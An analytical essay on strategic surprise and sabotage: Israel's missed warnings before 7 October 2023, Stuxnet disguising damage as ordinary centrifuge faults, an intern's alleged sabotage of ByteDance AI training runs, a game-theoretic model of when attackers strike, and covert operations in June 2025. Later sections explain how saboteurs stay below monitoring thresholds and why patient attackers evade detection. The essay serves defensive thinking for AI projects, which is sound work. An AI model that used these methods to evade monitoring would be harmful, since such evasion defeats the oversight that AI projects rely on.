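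Other commanders had not been told about the plan, so they had no chance to assess it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, learned of it only in late October 2023. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that Shlomi Binder, who headed the operations division, was never briefed on it either. Some officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the discussions told Ynet that if commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan, Southern Command might have requested and received more troops. This part of the failure resembles the American one in 2001, when information did not reach people who could have used it.

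### The warnings of 2023

The most persistent warnings came from an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, whom the military identifies only as V. She was a noncommissioned officer, junior in rank but with many years of experience. *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (Kempinski, 2026) reports that in late May 2023 Hamas's elite force, the Nukhba, rehearsed seizing a kibbutz and a military base, and that V. described the exercise in an email on 6 July. She pointed out how closely it matched Jericho Wall, but a colonel in the Gaza division dismissed her concerns.

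Many border sentries and working-level analysts also told their superiors that Hamas was preparing a large-scale attack, according to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. A later military review found other signs in the year before the attack, when Hamas had improved its ability to fire heavy barrages, hit observation posts with explosive drones and breach the border barrier.

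efrat.blog's *Oct. 7* (2026), a personal blog that relays Israeli press reports, adds two details that deserve some caution. Days before the attack, V. reportedly warned that Israel's sources might not give notice in time, and that about 90% of the intercepted material had received only a preliminary listen. The Gaza division then discussed the danger of a raid on 26 September without inviting her, and the analysts who thought the exercises were routine prevailed.

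### The last night

The following sequence comes from Ynet's reporting on the military and Michigan Public's (2025) summary of an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, into its own conduct.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Evening of 5 October onwards | Hamas gradually activates 45 SIM cards |
| About 9:30 p.m., 6 October | The Shin Bet and Military Intelligence notice the first signs of unusual activity |
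| 2:30 a.m., 7 October | Binder hears of it |
| 3:03 a.m. | The Shin Bet alerts other security bodies that several Hamas brigades are activating their phone networks, which could point to an attack |
| 4:30 a.m. | The head of the Shin Bet briefs his deputies, and a team goes south in case of an infiltration |
| 6:29 a.m. | The attack begins |

Israel therefore had about nine hours from the first signs and almost three and a half from the Shin Bet's alert. But officials had an innocent explanation for each sign. Shin Bet agents discounted the SIM cards because Hamas had activated about as many at the same time the year before. Ynet reported that Hamas had originally planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, so the earlier activations may have been preparation for the attack it postponed.

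Yaron Finkelman, who led Southern Command that night, had concluded in a 2022 discussion that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising an attack as an exercise, or if Israel mistook Hamas's heightened readiness for a reaction to an Israeli threat. The journalist Ronen Bergman reported that Finkelman himself misread Hamas's activity in both ways during a telephone assessment at 3:00 a.m.

### How Hamas came to look deterred

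In May 2021 Israel and Hamas fought for 11 days. The Israeli military concluded that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and would avoid another major war. FDD's *'IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians'* (2025) notes that the military's analysts saw Sinwar as a pragmatist. Many of them believed he wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel.

Hamas's behaviour seemed to confirm this. It stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israel avoided attacking Hamas operatives during that fighting to keep the two groups apart. It also let thousands of Gazans in to work, and many Israelis thought Hamas would not put that income at risk. When crowds gathered at the border fence in September 2023, Israeli officials thought they were protesting. The officials later determined that the demonstrations had given Hamas cover for planting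 explosives along the barrier.

A false calm of this kind is hard to expose because the restraint is real. Hamas did hold its fire, as it would have done if it were deterred, so an analyst who checked every report would have found them accurate and still wrongly concluded that Hamas was deterred. Some of the calm may not have been meant to deceive. Ynet reports that Hamas postponed its attack to improve the Nukhba's readiness, and a force that is not ready has other reasons to avoid fighting.

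Israeli investigators now believe that Hamas came close to carrying out the plan at least twice before October 2023. Reports date the first occasion to either the spring or the autumn of 2022, and the second to Passover 2023. Neither the Shin Bet nor Military Intelligence noticed at the time. If Hamas had attacked in April 2022, Israel would not yet have had the detailed version of the plan, which it found about a month later.

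Hamas also kept the date secret. Ali Barakeh, a Hamas official in exile, told the Associated Press two days after the attack that only a handful of commanders in Gaza had known the timing, and that Hamas's closest allies had not. He had an interest in clearing those allies of blame, so his account is weak evidence of what they knew. But his account fits the rest of the case, since Israel had a document describing the method and targets but almost no information about the timing.

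### The precedent of 1973

Israel had suffered a similar surprise fifty years earlier. On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies gather. The Agranat Commission blamed the failure on Military Intelligence's fixed belief, known as the "conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft and missiles that analysts thought it needed, so they explained its troop movements as an exercise.

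Earlier alerts had also proved false. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its army on alert, at considerable cost, after reports that Egypt would soon attack. No attack came, so the intelligence chiefs who had thought war unlikely had more influence in October, when they were wrong. The night before the war began, a well-placed Egyptian source finally told Israel that it would start the next day. The army had counted on at least 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves, but it got about ten. Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had already identified three of the failures that the military found in 2025: underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs and being unprepared to fight.

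### What the inquiries concluded

The Israeli military published its first findings on 27 February 2025 and admitted that it had not been prepared for a large-scale surprise attack. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that the investigators traced the failure to flawed assumptions about Hamas that went back years, and found a "broad failure in intelligence gathering and research".

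In November 2025, a committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, went further after reviewing 25 of the military's inquiries and interviewing 80 officials. According to JNS, it concluded that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" and that the surprise did not come from a lack of information. Israel National News reports that the committee identified six causes, including "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall.

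Ynet reports that the committee rated only nine of the military's 25 inquiries as thorough. It rated 11 as partial or lacking in conclusions, and five as unfit to learn from. The inquiry into the night before the attack was among the five, so the military's account of those hours is less reliable than its exact times suggest. The inquiry into Israel's beliefs about Hamas was one of the 11.

Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led a separate inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall since December 2025. It had not published its findings by early October 2026, according to a former military investigator quoted in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה*. The inquiry's preliminary conclusions appear in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, which relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan. The investigators think that the problem lay in how Israel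 interpreted its information, and that the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through three chiefs of staff. Numa was also surprised that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners who understood the culture.

Numa's mandate does not cover politicians. A state commission of inquiry could summon them, but the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has refused to establish one. According to Sharon's *High Court delays decision on October 7 state commission until after election*, Netanyahu argues that members chosen by the Supreme Court would be biased against the government. On 25 November 2026, after an election in which Netanyahu lost his majority, parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for a five-member commission. The bill needs three more readings, according to Karmel's *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission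 of inquiry*. The commission would have a year to produce an interim report.

### When every sign already has an explanation

IDA's researchers write that American agencies failed to connect the dots before 11 September, whereas Israeli leaders were unwilling to see the connections their own analysts had made. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, since Halevi and Binder had never seen the plan, but it does fit the officers who had seen it and did not believe it.

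Under Bayes' rule, more evidence can leave such a belief unchanged. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst puts the chance of an invasion in the coming months at 1% and then sees five independent signs, such as an exercise or a new unit for breaching fences. If each sign is twice as likely before an invasion as when Hamas is only building up its forces, the five together raise the chance to about 24%. If each is equally likely in both cases, the chance stays at 1%, however many signs the analyst sees.

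An analyst of the second kind can be careful and well informed. Armies that are building up their forces hold exercises, so the explanation was plausible each time. But almost nothing Hamas did to prepare could have counted against it. An AI company could make the same mistake if it attributed every intrusion into its network to routine espionage, since someone preparing to destroy its computers would begin in much the same way.

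The attack counts against the argument that a serious threat would give warning. Israel and Hamas had been openly hostile for decades, Hamas had prepared for years, and Israel had collected evidence of the preparations and often understood it. The first three premises held, but the attack still came as a surprise because the fourth did not hold for the people who controlled the troops.

The attack only partly supports Dahl's theory that officials act on precise intelligence. The Jericho Wall document was far more precise about place and method than anything the Americans had in August 2001. Dahl could reply that it gave no date and that nobody could show Hamas had decided to use it, but Israel did not need a date to station more soldiers on the border. Israeli officials privately told Bergman and Goldman that substantial reinforcements could have blunted or possibly prevented the attack.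 They were speaking with hindsight, but their claim is modest, because Ynet describes only a relatively small number of companies along the border that morning.

### Would better procedures have helped?

A defender of the argument can reply that this shows bad procedure. If someone had a standing duty to argue against the accepted explanation, it would be tested regularly, and visible preparation would become a useful warning again.

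After 1973, Israeli Military Intelligence set up a department to challenge prevailing assessments, and it still had one in 2023. In the weeks before the attack, the military also set up "red teams" to challenge its own assumptions. Ynet reports that they were to re-examine the mass protests at the fence and the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. They delivered their conclusions at the end of September 2023, largely agreeing with the prevailing view that Sinwar was acting pragmatically, and their next deadline was in November.

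One case cannot settle whether such teams work, especially since these started very late. Successful challenges elsewhere may also never become public, because the attacks they prevent do not happen. Still, the result supports Betts's doubts about making dissent an official duty, since people assigned to disagree may not find the right objection. V. had the right objection, believed it and had evidence for it, but she could not move troops. A more promising rule might require some modest precaution whenever a serious warning remains unresolved, even if most analysts disagree with it.

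The military has since adopted some new procedures. On 4 October 2026 its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation and told senior officers not to suppress critical thinking. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7* that the military will update its scenarios every six months and prepare for surprise attacks on several fronts "even when deterrence and warnings fail". It also intends to plan around what an enemy can do rather than what the enemy seems to want. Commanders who plan this way can be wrong about an enemy's intentions and still have enough soldiers at the border. But they have to prepare for many attacks that no enemy intends to make, and Zamir says the army must grow.

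## Sabotage disguised as malfunction: Stuxnet and the ByteDance intern

Israeli officers misjudged what Hamas would do, but they never doubted that it was hostile. A saboteur's target may know much less. If the damage looks like an ordinary fault, the people repairing it may go months or years without suspecting anyone.

This seems to have happened to the engineers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the computer worm Stuxnet was sabotaging equipment. Researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance say an intern did something similar to their AI training runs in 2024.

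### Stuxnet, 2007 to 2010

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, tall machines whose rotors spin at very high speed. At the time, Iran connected them in groups of 164, called cascades, and 18 cascades made up a module. Stuxnet infected the industrial controllers that ran this equipment and used them to stress the rotors. Most accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted making it.

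Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, analyzed Stuxnet's code. His *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two versions. The first raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and the second changed the speed of their rotors. The timeline below combines his account with two studies from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington: the institute's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) and Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010).

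| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Somebody submits a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code. No antivirus company understands what it is |
| Late 2007 | The first version is apparently active at Natanz, where Iran is setting up its first module |
| 2009 | The attackers switch to the second version, which can spread by itself |
| June to November 2009 | In the second module, the number of cascades enriching uranium falls from 12 to 6 |
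| November 2009 to January 2010 | Iran disconnects 11 of that module's 18 cascades |
| June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, comes across the second version |
| November 2010 | Iranian officials acknowledge a cyberattack on the country's nuclear sites |
| By February 2013 | The security company Symantec has worked out what the first version did |

Iran had plenty of strategic warning, since it knew which governments wanted to stop its nuclear programme, but it had no tactical warning. The first usable warning came when someone identified Stuxnet, which had apparently been active for about two and a half years.

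### Why the engineers saw faults

Iran's main centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on. Langner writes that Iran never got it to run reliably. But Iran could build IR-1s faster than they broke, and it designed the plant to keep running when they did. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system cut it off from its neighbours, and maintenance staff replaced it later. The control-room screens showed it as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots are visible even in the official press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit.

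According to Langner, the first version of Stuxnet could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once for every controller it infected, but Iranian engineers would have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. The worm instead monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the damage became catastrophic. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during an attack. An engineer who checked what had happened just before a breakdown might therefore have found nothing.

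The instruments did not reveal the attack either. While the first version was attacking, it sent the control room a recording of normal readings. The second version suspended the plant's own control program, so any screen that showed rotor speeds would have kept displaying the last normal values. Many accounts wrongly claim that the second version also sent a recording.

Unlike Hamas's restraint before October 2023, the readings at Natanz were false, so an independent check could have exposed them. Langner thinks the staff could eventually have heard the second version of Stuxnet at work if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall, because it slowed whole cascades almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. He also thinks anyone who thoroughly analysed the traffic between the controllers and the monitoring software would have noticed something wrong within hours,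 as his own laboratory did in 2010.

But they would have needed a reason to look, and like the defenders before Pearl Harbor, they suffered from a "poverty of expectations". Langner writes that working out what Stuxnet was for would have taken extreme effort in 2007, and that nobody at the time imagined such a thing.

Investigators found Stuxnet because the attackers became less careful. The second version used several previously unknown ways of breaking into Windows and stolen digital certificates, which were bound to interest antivirus researchers. It also still contained the first version's attack code, which no longer ran. Langner believes that without the second version, the first might never have been discovered. Any list of known sabotage probably leaves out the best-hidden cases, and nobody knows how many there are.

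### How many centrifuges did Iran lose?

The usual estimate is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues based it on reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz. Iran had decommissioned and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak, and the researchers inferred that the machines had broken.

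The researchers suspected Stuxnet for two main reasons. Its code contained a motor frequency almost identical to the IR-1's normal one. The timing also fitted a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". But the researchers could not confirm that Natanz used the particular equipment Stuxnet looked for. They also considered whether the second module simply contained badly made centrifuges, but thought this unlikely, though possible, partly because poor manufacturing would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

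Langner is more sceptical about the damage, though not about the attackers' intent. He points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in the IAEA's reports for 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

Iranian officials had good reason to play the attack down, and they did. Salehi said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm, while Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Production figures partly support them. Output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, and a separate report by the Institute for Science and International Security (2010) found no significant drop in monthly production later that year. According to Iran Times, the Iranian broadcaster PressTV quoted the institute as saying that Stuxnet had not stopped or even delayed the build-up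 of enriched uranium. PressTV left out the institute's view that the effect was significant and that the attack had rattled the Iranians, who probably did not know what was breaking their centrifuges.

The normal failure rate helps explain the engineers' confusion. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that as many as 10% of the centrifuges might break in a year, or about 870 at a plant of this size. If Stuxnet did destroy 1,000, it caused roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakages in a few months. That should have worried the engineers, but they could reasonably have blamed a bad batch of parts.

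### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. Tian was a student at Peking University and worked in the company's commercialisation technology team. The case became widely known in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company then confirmed it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a project.

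ByteDance said that reports of more than 8,000 affected processors and losses of over $10 million were seriously exaggerated, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The company also said that the interference had affected a research project but no official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

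In November 2024 ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), costs and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters story, notes that suing an intern for so much money is unusual in China. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still before the higher court on 13 October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

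Tian gave his own account in a podcast that month, and several people who had worked with him published a detailed reply the day it came out. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) presents the competing versions, which differ greatly on how long the interference lasted.

| Account | Period in 2024 | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal notice, November 2024 | June to July | Training runs for the team's research |
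| Tian, October 2026 | About ten days | One other intern's programs, about five times |
| Five named witnesses, October 2026 | March to the end of July | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |

Tian says that the other intern had been taking computing time from colleagues and stopping their programs, and that complaints to a manager achieved nothing. Tian admits breaking the rules and wasting people's time, but denies poisoning the models.

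The witnesses include the lead author of LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and two lead authors of Goku, which generates video. iFeng checked some of their public profiles and found links to ByteDance and Goku, which is better evidence of who they are than of what they say happened. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives more of their chronology and describes it as one side's account. The witnesses say that LlamaGen's training runs began failing in strange ways in mid-March, that the faults looked like hardware trouble, and that they caught Tian in the act on 30 July. By mid-October 2026, Tian had not publicly answered the detailed allegations.

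All three accounts come from people with something at stake. ByteDance is suing Tian, Tian has raised nearly $30 million for a new company, and the witnesses say he ruined months of their work. If the witnesses are right, an AI project spent more than four months treating sabotage as a technical problem. Even in ByteDance's shorter version, it could have done so for weeks.

Both ByteDance and Tian trace his behaviour to a grievance about computing resources. That would have been a weak warning sign, because researchers often complain about their share of the processors and very few of them sabotage anyone. If the witnesses are right, the sabotage also began before the grievance. They say that the first project to suffer used fewer than 100 processors, at a time when nobody was monopolising the team's computing.

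### When should an attacker wait?

In both cases the target suffered a long series of small attacks, but a project that investigates its small troubles may still get no notice of a large one. *Timing of cyber conflict*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev (2014), gives a reason for this doubt. It models an attacker who has one means of getting at a target's computers, such as a software flaw unknown to the target or a helper on the staff, and must decide when to use it.

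Each year, the attacker sees how much is at stake and either strikes or waits. The attacker knows how often high and low stakes occur in general, but not when they will come. The decision depends on four quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the means of attack will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it unused.
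- The discount factor, w, measures how much the attacker values next year compared with this year. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.
- V is the value of having the means of attack at all, including the chance of using it later.

If the stakes this year are s, striking brings s now plus wSV from possible later use. Waiting brings wPV. The attacker should therefore strike when s + wSV is at least wPV, which means when s reaches the threshold

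T = w(P − S)V.

Axelrod and Iliev do not print this formula, but it follows from their equation for V:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV.

Here Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G(T) is the average stakes in years when they do.

For example, suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The equation then simplifies to V = (1 − T)² ÷ (2(1 − wP)). Solving it together with the formula for T, with w and P both set to 0.9, gives the results below.

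| Stealth, S | Threshold, T | Value, V | Share of years in which the attacker would strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.63 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 51% |

In the first row, the attacker is no more likely to lose the weapon by using it than by leaving it alone, so the attacker strikes however little is at stake. In the last row, using the weapon will almost certainly give it away, so the attacker saves it for the half of years when the most is at stake.

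The difference between the last two rows is modest because high stakes are common in this example. Axelrod and Iliev point out that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, which makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the stakes are 1 in an ordinary year but 100 in a crisis, which comes on average once in twenty years. With w and P still at 0.9 and S at 0.1, the threshold is about 16, so the attacker does nothing in ordinary years. In about two cases out of three, the weapon stops working before a crisis arrives. In the rest, the attacker uses it with no smaller attack beforehand.

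A major incident may therefore come without minor ones before it. The attacks a project sees in quiet times come disproportionately from attackers who lose little by being noticed or whose access will not last. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what happens while the stakes are low, because an attacker with better weapons may be waiting.

Some of their figures suggest that waiting can be practical. Over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, so an attacker who kept such a flaw secret could expect it to remain usable for a long time. These figures are more than a decade old. If people or AI systems now find flaws faster, persistence is lower, and the model predicts that attackers will use the flaws they have sooner and for lower stakes.

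### How well the model fits

Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet had poor persistence and fairly good stealth, which gave the attackers reason to use it at once. The second version depended on four unknown software flaws, and fixing any of them might have disabled part of it. Langner's analysis suggests the first version had a similar problem, since Iran kept changing the layout of its cascades in ways that would have made the attack useless. Axelrod and Iliev also say Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months, but the sample from 2007 suggests it was longer.

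The model may also help explain why an insider would act over something small. An intern's access has low persistence because it ends with the internship, and colleagues who are used to failed training runs may take a long time to suspect sabotage. An attacker in this position has little reason to wait for higher stakes.

Another of Axelrod and Iliev's cases fits their model badly. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, during a dispute with Japan over a fishing captain. China supplied 97% of world exports and could probably have kept this power for years by not using it. After the cutoff, Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important. A defender might conclude that governments do not always wait when the model says they should.

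The model assumes that the attacker has a single weapon, while a real attacker may have several and use the less valuable ones early, which would give the target some notice. It also assumes that the attacker knows S and P, which are hard to estimate in practice, especially because both depend on how vigilant the target is. This year's stakes do not affect next year's in the model, although real crises often build on one another. The target never responds, and Axelrod and Iliev suggest that a fuller treatment would use game theory to let both sides learn and adapt. They also admit that the attackers behind Stuxnet may have given too little weight to the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage.

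Patience also depends on what the attacker wants. Axelrod and Iliev expect criminals who sell stolen card details, and terrorists who simply want to do harm, to strike as soon and as often as they can, because their stakes are much the same every year. Langner speculates that by 2009 Stuxnet's creators had come to see it as a field experiment with a new kind of weapon and no longer cared much about being caught. An attacker who wants to test a weapon or show it off may use it even when saving it would be the better choice under Axelrod and Iliev's model.

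The Conversation's *New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* (2014) suggests that the model's simplicity may be a strength for now, because strategists have only begun to think about these weapons. This seems fair if a project uses the model to question the assumption that a serious attacker will start small. The model is much less useful for predicting when a particular attacker will strike.

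### Looking for sabotage among the faults

However, sabotage has effects, so a project that tracks its faults and investigates the unexplained ones should be able to find it. In Langner's view, a thorough check at Natanz would have taken only hours, and the witnesses at ByteDance say they eventually caught someone.

The figures from Natanz give a rough idea of what monitoring could detect. If a plant has 8,692 centrifuges, 10% fail each year, and the failures are independent, about 217 would break in a typical quarter, and chance would usually move that number up or down by about 15. The loss of 1,000 in one quarter would be unmistakable. A saboteur who broke only 22 extra machines per quarter, a tenth more than normal, would be hard to spot at first. After a year, the plant would have lost 87 more than expected, about three times the usual yearly variation, which would be hard to attribute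 to chance.

So monitoring limits how much damage an attacker can do while staying hidden. The saboteur in this example has destroyed about 1% of the plant by the time the numbers look suspicious. An AI company could monitor for sabotage in a similar way by recording how often its training runs fail and how many of those failures its engineers can explain. It would need records that the saboteur could not alter, because the screens at Natanz would have shown the plant running normally during the sabotage.

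A count of failures can show that something is wrong but not that a person is responsible, because accidental faults also come in clusters. A bad batch of parts or a faulty software update can cause dozens in a week, and a company that called in its security team every time would soon stop listening to that team. Suspicion may also fall on the wrong person. An iFeng report from July 2026 quotes ByteDance insiders who say that Tian repeatedly denied attacking the training runs and blamed another intern.

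Monitoring also does little against the patient attacker in the model, who causes no faults until the day of the attack. It may make small attacks rarer and so make the project look safer than it is. Better monitoring lowers S, because the target is more likely to discover the weapon once the attacker uses it. In the uniform example, lowering S from 0.5 to 0.1 helps the defender by cutting the weapon's value by about a third. But it also raises the threshold, so the remaining attacks come when more is at stake. Finding and repairing flaws before anyone uses them lowers P instead. This takes some weapons away from attackers and gives attackers who still have one a reason to use it early, when the stakes are lower.

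Targets that have learned to expect sabotage can still struggle to establish what happened. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Further blasts hit the site in April 2021, more than ten years after the discovery of Stuxnet. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes conflicting accounts from officials and news reports of what caused the 2021 blasts. The first reports denied any harm to the plant, but Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges.

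## The covert operations of June 2025 in Russia and Iran

Stuxnet's creators had to hide the attack itself, for years if they could. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed once the attack begins only has to hide the preparations. Ukraine and Israel both attacked this way in June 2025, from inside the territory of an enemy that already knew they were hostile.

### Ukraine's Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, 117 small drones flew out through the opened roofs of wooden cabins on trucks parked near Russian air bases to attack the bombers there. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had planned the operation, which it called Spider's Web. The drones struck four bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU had also targeted a fifth base, but the munitions exploded on the way there.

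Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), said the preparations took one year, six months and nine days, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2025). The SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence* describes a front company in Chelyabinsk, Russia, with premises near an office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The company bought five trucks and hired drivers, who carried ordinary cargo to make the business look real.

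Artem and Kateryna Tymofeyev, a Ukrainian couple who had moved to Russia in 2018, ran the company. Kohanets, in *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU’s Operation Spiderweb*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the couple took polygraph tests in Ukraine before the SBU trusted them. They then assembled about 150 drones and eight cabins in roughly a week.

Very few people knew the whole plan. Maliuk said that the people who made the drones did not know about Spider's Web, and those who built the cabins did not know that drones would go inside. After training, the pilots learned their targets only on the day of the attack, once the SBU had taken their phones. The Tymofeyevs had crossed into Kazakhstan four days earlier, posing as tourists, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*.

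The drivers thought they were delivering prefabricated houses. Russia arrested four of them and held them for more than a year. Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026) reports that a Moscow court released them on 16 September 2026, after prosecutors conceded that the evidence of their involvement was insufficient. The case was still open, but the concession is useful evidence because it comes from the Russian side. Almost all the other information about the preparations comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to make the operation sound clever.

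Ukraine's damage figure is much higher than the independent ones. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* collects counts by open-source analysts, including the Ukrainian groups CyberBoroshno and Dnipro Osint. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports the American figures, and its *Russia says it will repair bombers damaged by Ukraine's drones* reports Russia's position. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* gives one of the lowest independent totals.

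| Estimate by | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| SBU | 41 hit |
| CyberBoroshno, from video | 22 damaged |
| US officials | Up to 20 hit, of which about 10 destroyed |
| Dnipro Osint, from satellite images | 15 destroyed or critically damaged |
| Arms Control Association | Most likely 12, including 11 bombers |
| Russian government | Some damaged, none destroyed |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different evidence. Video shows a drone reaching an aircraft, but some drones may not have exploded, and satellite images show only damage large enough to see from above. The American officials thought Ukraine's figure was double the true number, but they still called the attack highly significant.

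### What Russia had a chance to notice

Russia had been fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine for more than three years, so it had all the strategic warning it could want. People in Russia also came across parts of the plan several times:

- The FSB questioned the Tymofeyevs for three hours when they came back from Ukraine.
- Russia bans imports of the solar panels and batteries that kept the drones charged. The SBU bribed customs officers to let them through.
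- About 300 km into a journey of 3,200 km, a driver noticed that a cabin roof had shifted, and found drones inside.
- Another truck had electrical trouble and later exploded, killing the driver. Mediazona places the explosion during the launch on 1 June.

The driver who found the drones called Artem Tymofeyev in shock. On Maliuk's instructions, Tymofeyev told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The driver couldn't see any explosives, so he believed him, repaired the roof with the help of a local tractor driver and drove on.

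The SBU says its agents had left Russia before the drivers set out for the airfields. If that is true, and the Tymofeyevs left four days before the attack, he found the drones within those four days. A call to the police could have given Russia tactical warning and at least one truck, with its contents, to examine.

The secret also had to last longer than planned. In UNN's *Those Who Work in the Shadows*, Maliuk says he wanted to attack before 9 May but lost a month because the drivers drank heavily at Easter and were unavailable again over the May holidays. Russia didn't find the drones during the extra month.

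Russia could have made more use of its strategic warning. Satellite images from May show aircraft parked in the open at the Belaya air base in Siberia. Hangars would have made the attack harder for the drone pilots, much as hardened cockpit doors would have hindered the hijackers in 2001.

### Israel's attack on Iran

Before dawn on 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and missile sites, including Natanz. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that at 3 a.m. about 70 commandos already inside Iran opened fire with drones and missiles on anti-aircraft batteries and ballistic missile launchers.

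FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025) reports that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, spent months smuggling parts for hundreds of drones into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers. *Revealed* (Shoval, 2025) describes covert operations lasting years. These accounts can both be true, since Mossad could have used an older network to prepare this attack. An Israeli official quoted in Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals* described a drone base near Tehran and weapons hidden in smuggled vehicles. He said Iranian intelligence had noticed none of it, but an Israeli official is unlikely to know everything the Iranians noticed.

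The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) judges that the covert strikes on launchers probably made it harder for Iran to retaliate immediately with missiles. Iran first responded about six hours later, by launching more than 100 drones.

Israel also killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists and said openly that it had targeted them. The killings continued over the following days. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025) notes that two weeks after the first strikes, Iranian media confirmed the death of another scientist, Soleiman Soleimani.

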